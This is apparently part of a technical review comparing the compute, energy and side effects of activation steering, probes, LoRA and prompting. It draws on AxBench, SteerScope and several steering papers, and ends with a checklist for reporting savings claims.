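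Training the largest version of the classifier used about 24.4 Wh, counting both CPU and GPU energy, on a machine with two RTX A5000 cards. Computing the vectors took about 0.0073 Wh per 1,000 tokens, so training used as much energy as processing about 3.3 million tokens. In the earlier FLOP calculations, fitting a linear probe took almost no compute compared with running a 70B model. But fitting can matter when the classifier is larger and the language model smaller, or when training runs inefficiently.

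The study estimates that its method uses about 100 times less energy than a GPT-4o query. This comparison is much less reliable than the study's measurements, because the 0.42 Wh figure for GPT-4o is an estimate from other work and covers a query of 400 tokens. The ratio is about 58 if that query is compared with 1,000 tokens from the study's method, and about 144 if both are compared per token.

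*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the energy used for probing from GPU time. Testing what three models knew, saving their activations and fitting the probes took about 30 GPU-hours on an A100, which the paper converts to 12 kWh. This matches a constant draw of 400 watts, the A100's rated power. For each model, testing knowledge took up to seven hours and saving activations took up to three. Fitting one probe took less than a minute, which at 400 watts would use less than 7 Wh.

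Studies of steering have come closer to the experiment needed, but they measured only time and memory, not energy. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) ran Llama 3.3 70B on four H100s with 80 prompts, first without steering and then with each of three steering methods. Average times per token differed by at most 0.67 milliseconds, or about 1%, and one of the steered versions was faster than the unsteered model. The paper reasonably attributes the differences to noise.

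However, the unsteered model took 60.9 milliseconds per token, while four H100s can read its weights in about 10.5. Delays other than reading the weights took up most of the time and could have hidden the overhead of steering, so the result may not hold for a fast serving engine. The paper makes no claim about batches, which partly acknowledges this limit.

*Dr. No* (2026) uses features from a sparse autoencoder to steer a model that answers questions about images. Ten questions took 839 ± 11 milliseconds without steering and 847 ± 12 with it, over five rounds each. The 8-millisecond difference is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 7, so the reported 1% overhead could easily be zero or 2%. Installing the steering hooks took 2.9 seconds once per session, about as long as steering would add over 3,600 questions. Neither study reports power.

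### A test with the method on and off

A researcher could fill this gap with equipment that many laboratories already have. The test would need a machine with no other jobs, a wall meter, and NVML's running total for each GPU. The steps might be:

1. Load the model, wait until the machine settles, and record its idle power.
2. Run a fixed set of prompts in the normal serving engine, with no steering code installed.
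3. Run the same prompts with the steering code installed and a vector of zeros.
4. Run them again with the real steering vector.
5. Repeat all three settings in alternating order, so that changes in temperature don't favour one of them.

The difference between the second and third steps is the energy the software adds. Without the third step, a researcher couldn't tell whether extra energy use came from a badly written hook or from steering itself.

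Each setting needs two kinds of run. In one, every reply has the same fixed length, so that the researcher can measure the energy steering adds per token. In the other, the model stops on its own, because steering may make replies longer or shorter. The researcher can then rate these replies and calculate the energy used per acceptable reply. For a probe, the researcher would compare runs with the probe on and off. The wall meter would be especially important here because saving activations also uses the CPU and main memory.

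Suppose the unsteered run takes 100 seconds at an average of 400 watts, and the steered run takes 103 seconds at 395 watts. The energies are 40,000 and 40,685 joules, so steering uses 1.7% more energy although it takes 3% longer. If the machine draws 100 watts when idle, subtracting the idle energy from each run leaves 30,000 and 30,385 joules, an increase of 1.3%. The 1.7% figure matters to an operator who keeps the machine only for this job, while the 1.3% figure is closer to the increase in the energy used by the computation itself.

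Other energy studies use parts of this design. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (2026) generates at least 200 tokens per run, which takes about two seconds, so that NVML's total updates several times. It repeats each setting ten times and reports the spread. *Babbling Suppression* (2026) compares code generation with and without a method for stopping needless output. The team ran no other jobs on the machine and checked that it was idle before each run.

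Measuring energy separately for the prompt and the answer would also help, since some methods steer only the prompt. *Towards Green AI* (2026) does this by matching power samples, taken every 0.1 seconds, to the times when tokens appear. Fast models generate several tokens between samples, so the totals for the prompt and the answer are more reliable than the values for single tokens. The study ran each trial only once, which wouldn't be enough to detect a small overhead.

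The number of repeats needed depends on how much the runs vary. In *Small Talk, Big Impact*, GPU energy was 0.202 ± 0.096 Wh per reply, mostly because prompts and replies differed in length. If 0.096 is the standard deviation, a researcher comparing unrelated replies would need about 35,000 replies per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the same prompts and fixed lengths, the energy of a whole run might vary by only 1%, in which case about 16 runs per setting would be enough.

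A researcher could measure the vector addition alone by replaying it thousands of times on saved activations, as Jain and colleagues did with the parts of a model. Their results for parts that used less than 5 millijoules still varied by about 20% or more. *PowerSensor3* (2025) describes an external sensor intended to avoid such long artificial runs, which can be less realistic than normal use. Measuring the whole system matters more to an operator because it includes the delays and copying that usually use far more energy than the addition.

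## What makes a comparison between methods fair?

An operator who wants polite replies can write an instruction, train a LoRA adapter or use a steering vector. The time one reply takes is a poor guide to which method needs the least compute, because the three need very different amounts of preparation. The full cost of a method is

full cost = data + fitting + search + n × running cost

Data covers writing and labelling the examples. Fitting covers computing one vector or training one adapter. Search covers testing every setting the operator tries, including generating text for those tests. The last term multiplies the number of uses, n, by the compute or energy the method adds to each use. All terms have to be in the same unit, such as FLOPs, GPU-hours or watt-hours.

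Comparing the total compute and energy of two methods makes sense only when they succeed equally often and degrade the rest of the output equally. For example, a steering vector that takes half the compute of a LoRA adapter isn't a saving if the steered model's replies are polite but don't answer the question.

### Counting the search

Suppose an operator has 50,000 tokens of polite and rude examples for Llama 3.1 8B. One forward pass over them takes 8 × 10^14 FLOP and gives a candidate vector for each of the 32 layers. The operator then tests every layer at 10 strengths on 100 prompts, with 200 tokens for each prompt and its reply. These tests process 6.4 million tokens and take 1.0 × 10^17 FLOP, about 130 times as much as fitting the vectors.

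Training a LoRA adapter takes about 4N FLOP per token, counting the forward pass and the gradients. Three passes over the 50,000 tokens therefore take 4.8 × 10^15 FLOP. Setting up steering takes 21 times as much compute as this one training run.

That comparison is unfair to steering because the operator searched 320 settings for the vector and none for LoRA. LoRA also has settings to tune, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the values) and the rank. Training an adapter and testing it on the same 100 prompts takes 5.1 × 10^15 FLOP per setting, whereas testing one more steering setting takes 3.2 × 10^14. Trying 20 LoRA settings would therefore take about as much compute as searching the 320 steering settings.

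| Method | Settings tried | Set-up compute |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, one run without a test | 1 | 4.8 × 10^15 FLOP |
| LoRA, 5 learning rates × 4 ranks | 20 | 1.0 × 10^17 FLOP |
| LoRA, 10 learning rates × 5 ranks | 50 | 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP |
| Steering, every layer and strength | 320 | 1.0 × 10^17 FLOP |
| Steering, best layer first, then strength | 42 | 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP |
| Steering, middle layer only | 10 | 4.0 × 10^15 FLOP |

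An operator who fixes the layer in advance can set up steering with less compute than a single LoRA run, but may miss the layer that works best. Comparing layers at one strength, before tuning the strength, carries a smaller risk of missing the best layer, since another layer might do better at a different strength.

A person or model also has to judge the replies. If an 8B model reads 500 tokens to rate each one, judging adds 8 × 10^14 FLOP per setting. The full steering search then takes 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP and the 20-setting LoRA search takes 1.2 × 10^17, so LoRA again takes less compute.

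FLOPs also don't measure how long a method takes. An H100 could finish one LoRA run in about 12 seconds at Meta's training speed. Generating the 6.4 million test tokens would take at least 8.5 hours one reply at a time, but about five minutes in batches of 100.

The number of uses hardly affects the choice between steering and LoRA, because an adapter merged into the weights adds no compute per token and a steering vector adds almost none. It matters much more when comparing steering with prompting. Steering saves about 5.2 × 10^7 FLOP per token compared with a cached 100-token instruction, so the model has to generate 2 billion tokens, or 10 million replies of 200 tokens, before the savings equal the compute used in the full steering search. Finding a good prompt also takes some compute. Trying 20 wordings of 100 tokens each on the same test prompts takes about 10^16 FLOP, a tenth of the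 full steering search.

### Prompting, training and steering on the same concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of steering on 500 concepts. The model has to answer an ordinary request, such as "Write a poem", while working in a concept such as baseball. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

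score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a reply that ignores the request scores 0. A fluent poem that mentions baseball often but only partly answers the request scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5.

The scores below are for two Gemma 2 models, with the steering methods applied at layer 20. ReFT-r1 is a steering vector that Wu and colleagues trained by gradient descent.

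| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | Not reported |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Prompting did best on both models. The difference of averages takes the least compute to fit, but it got less than a third of prompting's score. The lower fitting compute is therefore not a saving on this task, because using the method more would not raise its quality to match prompting's. Trained vectors did much better than the difference of averages, and on the larger model ReFT-r1 slightly outperformed LoRA.

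For the benchmark, Wu and colleagues tried only 14 strengths on ten requests per concept, with replies of up to 128 tokens, for a total of at most 17,920 tokens per concept. The full search in the politeness example uses 357 times as many, mostly because it also covers every layer and uses more test prompts. An operator who has to find the right layer would need more compute than the benchmark's set-up suggests.

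In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that badly chosen features held the sparse autoencoders back. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, used the posts' user-assigned tags as labels, and looked for features active on posts with a particular tag. They kept the 50 best matches for each forum and tested each one at 20 strengths on 20 requests. If the replies were as long as AxBench's, each feature took 51,200 tokens, nearly three times AxBench's budget. For most forums, the whole procedure fits within 24 hours on one H100 server.

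With features chosen this way, sparse autoencoders scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA on several forums, though still below prompting. But the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, and the forum tags are simpler. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the original concepts, and LoRA might have too if Jørgensen and Hansen had trained it on the tags. They also kept only features that a separate measure predicted would steer well. Their result shows that a dictionary contains some good steering vectors, but that doesn't help an operator whose concept those vectors don't cover.

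Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline, because developers train models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable for a study of what activations represent, but it doesn't matter to an operator choosing a method, because the developer has already paid for that training.

### Methods that narrow the gap

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measures how prompting changes a model's activations. Heyman and Vandeputte ran the same replies through a model with and without the instruction and subtracted the activations. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength to every token. Their method, A-PSR, adds a vector at every layer and uses a small probe to set its strength for each token. The best version is trained to reproduce the activations that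 the prompt would have caused.

A-PSR scored higher than prompting on AxBench with both models, reaching 0.871 with the 2B model and 1.120 with the 9B model, but the 2B model's replies became noticeably less relevant to the request. The method can also shift compute into preparing training data. In a separate test on personality traits, Heyman and Vandeputte generated 1,000 prompted replies for each trait and had a judge remove the bad ones before training.

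Other methods train one network for many concepts. *DIAL* (2026) describes an adapter that takes the text of an instruction and computes a change to each activation, so a new concept needs no further training. On Gemma 2 9B, the adapter scored 1.059 on AxBench's concepts, compared with 1.049 for prompting. On concepts held out of training, it scored 1.036, compared with 1.060 for prompting. These differences are too small to rank the methods. Prompting scored 1.075 on the same model in the original AxBench results, so its score differed by 0.026 between the two studies, which is more than the adapter's lead of 0.010. Combining the adapter with prompting gave a much clearer gain, with scores of 1.198 on AxBench's concepts and 1.218 on the held-out ones.

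Training DIAL's adapter took 4.06 GPU-hours on H200s, compared with 18.89 for FLAS and 102.39 for HyperSteer, two earlier methods that also work from a concept's description. Spread over 500 concepts, DIAL's training takes 29 seconds of GPU time per concept and HyperSteer's about 12 minutes. An operator who needs only one concept would have to count the whole training run, unless someone had already published the adapter. DIAL also uses the same steering strength for every concept, so it avoids AxBench's search for the best strength for each one.

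*DIAL*'s speed tests show how much batch size can affect a comparison. One baseline, classifier-free guidance, computes next-token predictions with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference, which takes two forward passes per token. In vLLM on an H200, guidance kept 86% of the unsteered model's throughput with one reply at a time but only 41% with 256 at once, while DIAL kept 96% to 99% at every batch size. Testing only single replies would have greatly understated DIAL's advantage over guidance. With a single reply, the GPU can probably read the weights once for both passes, but in a large batch the extra arithmetic slows it down much more.

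### Steering and fine-tuning on reasoning

In a review published at ACL 2026, Ostermann and colleagues found that researchers mostly compare steering methods with each other or with prompting. Comparisons with fine-tuning and LoRA-like methods are limited, so there is little evidence about when steering should replace training.

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) provides one such comparison. The task is to decide whether a conclusion follows from two premises. Models often judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. For example, "All flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, but its conclusion is plausible.

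Maraia and colleagues pair each argument with an abstract version, such as "All X need Y". Small networks learn to predict the abstract version's activations from the original's. For each new argument, the model runs twice. The networks make their prediction from the first run's activations, and the software blends the predicted activations into several layers during the second run.

The score is accuracy multiplied by one minus the belief bias. Belief bias is the gap in accuracy between arguments where logic and plausibility agree and those where they conflict. A model with 95% accuracy on the first kind and 75% on the second averages 85% with a 20-point gap, so it scores 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%. The fine-tuning baseline is PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, and the prompting baseline is chain-of-thought, in which the model is told to reason step by step before answering.

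| Model, English arguments | Unmodified | Steering | Fine-tuning | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 95.4 | 98.6 | 81.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 69.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 34.3 |

Maraia and colleagues found that steering clearly beat chain-of-thought and roughly matched fine-tuning, except on Mistral-7B, where steering was 8 points ahead of fine-tuning. But they didn't test the methods equally. The steering scores average three splits of the data, while the baselines used only one because compute was limited. They write that they ran the baselines on only three models, although their results list English scores for six. They also chose the steering strength from ten values.

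The averages for other languages are also misleading because they cover different sets of models. For six widely used languages, the paper reports an average of 85.6 for steering across six models and 85.4 for fine-tuning across only three. On the three models that have both results, steering averages 83.5, about 2 points below fine-tuning. For Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, the same correction changes a reported 1.5-point lead for steering into a lead of about 3 points for fine-tuning.

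Steering has no advantage under the full-cost formula here either. Compute is counted here in forward passes over one argument, assumed to be 100 tokens long. Each split leaves about 1,850 English arguments for training and 930 for testing. Three epochs of fine-tuning and one test take about 12,000 passes. Steering takes about 14,000 to process both versions of the training arguments and test ten strengths, not counting the training of the small networks. In use, the fine-tuned model needs one pass per question and the steered model needs two. Chain-of-thought needs no training, but a 200-token explanation triples the tokens per question, and the model has to generate the explanation one token at a time.

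Steering's advantage in this case is that the operator can switch it off, which matters because it has side effects. At the best steering strengths, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by up to 5%. On a general knowledge test, accuracy fell more in factual subjects than in reasoning ones. Maraia and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can also make a model forget things, so a fair comparison would require running the same tests on the fine-tuned models.

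### What steering damages

Most steering methods have a strength setting, and raising it usually increases both the intended effect and the damage. A researcher can therefore make a method look better by accepting more damage. Heyman and Vandeputte avoid this in their tests of personality traits by adjusting each method's strength until its replies are as coherent as prompted ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, prompting scored 71.6 out of 100 for expressing the traits. The difference of averages scored 74.8 when coherence could drop to 80 out of 100. At prompting's level of coherence, it scored 34.8, while A-PSR scored 83.9.

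In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues introduced SteerScope, a set of 15 measures that also covers knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. They tested 23 methods on the two Gemma 2 models, including prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning. To get one figure for damage, they put 11 of the losses on a common scale and averaged them with equal weight.

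No activation steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also doing more damage. This held for both models, even though A-PSR beat prompting on AxBench's overall score. The table gives changes in the 0-to-2 ratings for Gemma 2 2B. The last column averages results for requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Relevance lost, other languages |
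|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

A-PSR gained 0.36 more than prompting in concept expression but lost 0.37 more in relevance. That trade might suit an operator who needs a stronger effect than a prompt can give. The difference-of-averages method is hard to justify on these figures, because it lost almost as much relevance as it gained in concept expression, and it lost a similar amount of fluency. Methods with trained interventions generally did better.

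For most methods, the concept came through about as strongly in other languages as in English, but the damage was greater, so an operator who tests only in English could underestimate it. Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated measures, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. This suggests that the concepts overlap inside the model and that an operator can't predict the side effects from the size of the vector alone.

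In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20, which may not suit all of them, and chose each method's strength using the same examples they used to evaluate it. They tested full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts because of limited compute. They also used equal weights, so an operator who cares only about fluency might rank the methods differently.

The suite also measures how much data each method needs. HyperSteer and the difference of averages kept a relatively large part of their effect with a few examples, while A-PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more. If people have to write the examples, the number needed can matter more than the compute for fitting.

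### How failures cancel a saving

The compute for one acceptable reply, like energy per completed task, has to include failed attempts. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the user keeps asking until one succeeds, the average number of attempts is 1/p.

Replacing a cached 100-token instruction with a steering vector saves about 0.3% of the FLOPs per token. If 95% of prompted replies are acceptable, that saving disappears once only 94.7% of steered replies are acceptable, a difference too small to detect in a test on 100 prompts.

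Heyman and Vandeputte's results for instructions about format, such as how many sections a reply should have, give a more realistic example. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of the instructions when prompted and 71.3% when steered with a version of A-PSR that had similar coherence. If failed replies were retried, prompting would need 1.17 attempts on average and A-PSR 1.40, or 20% more generated text. With both the prompt and a single-layer version of their method, the model followed 93.1% of the instructions, again with similar coherence. This would take 1.07 attempts, 8% fewer than prompting alone. Steering may therefore save more compute when it is added to a prompt than when it replaces one.

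Retries help only if failures are partly random. A vector that fails on a request may fail on it every time, so the operator would need to fall back on the prompt. If steering handles 80% of requests and the prompt handles the rest, the model generates an average of 1.2 replies per request, and the operator would have used less compute by prompting from the start. Detecting failures also takes compute if another model has to read every reply.

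### What to report

| Item | What a savings claim should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The method and software, and how well someone tuned them | Desai and colleagues' 41-fold speedup came mostly from a baseline that repeated the forward pass for every layer |
| Hardware | GPU model and number, precision, serving software | A hook that stops vLLM replaying its recording costs more on a fast GPU |
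| Batch size | Replies generated at once, and their length | Guidance kept 86% of throughput with one reply and 41% with 256 |
| Search budget | Settings, test prompts and tokens, for every method | Testing 320 settings took about 130 times the compute of fitting the vectors |
| Quality | Success rate and side effects at the chosen strength | At equal coherence, one vector's score fell from 74.8 to 34.8 |
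| Energy boundary | GPU only, whole machine, or building | GPU sensors miss the processor, main memory and cooling |
| Number of uses | Tokens or requests over which the set-up cost is spread | A fully searched vector needs 2 billion tokens to repay its set-up against a cached prompt |
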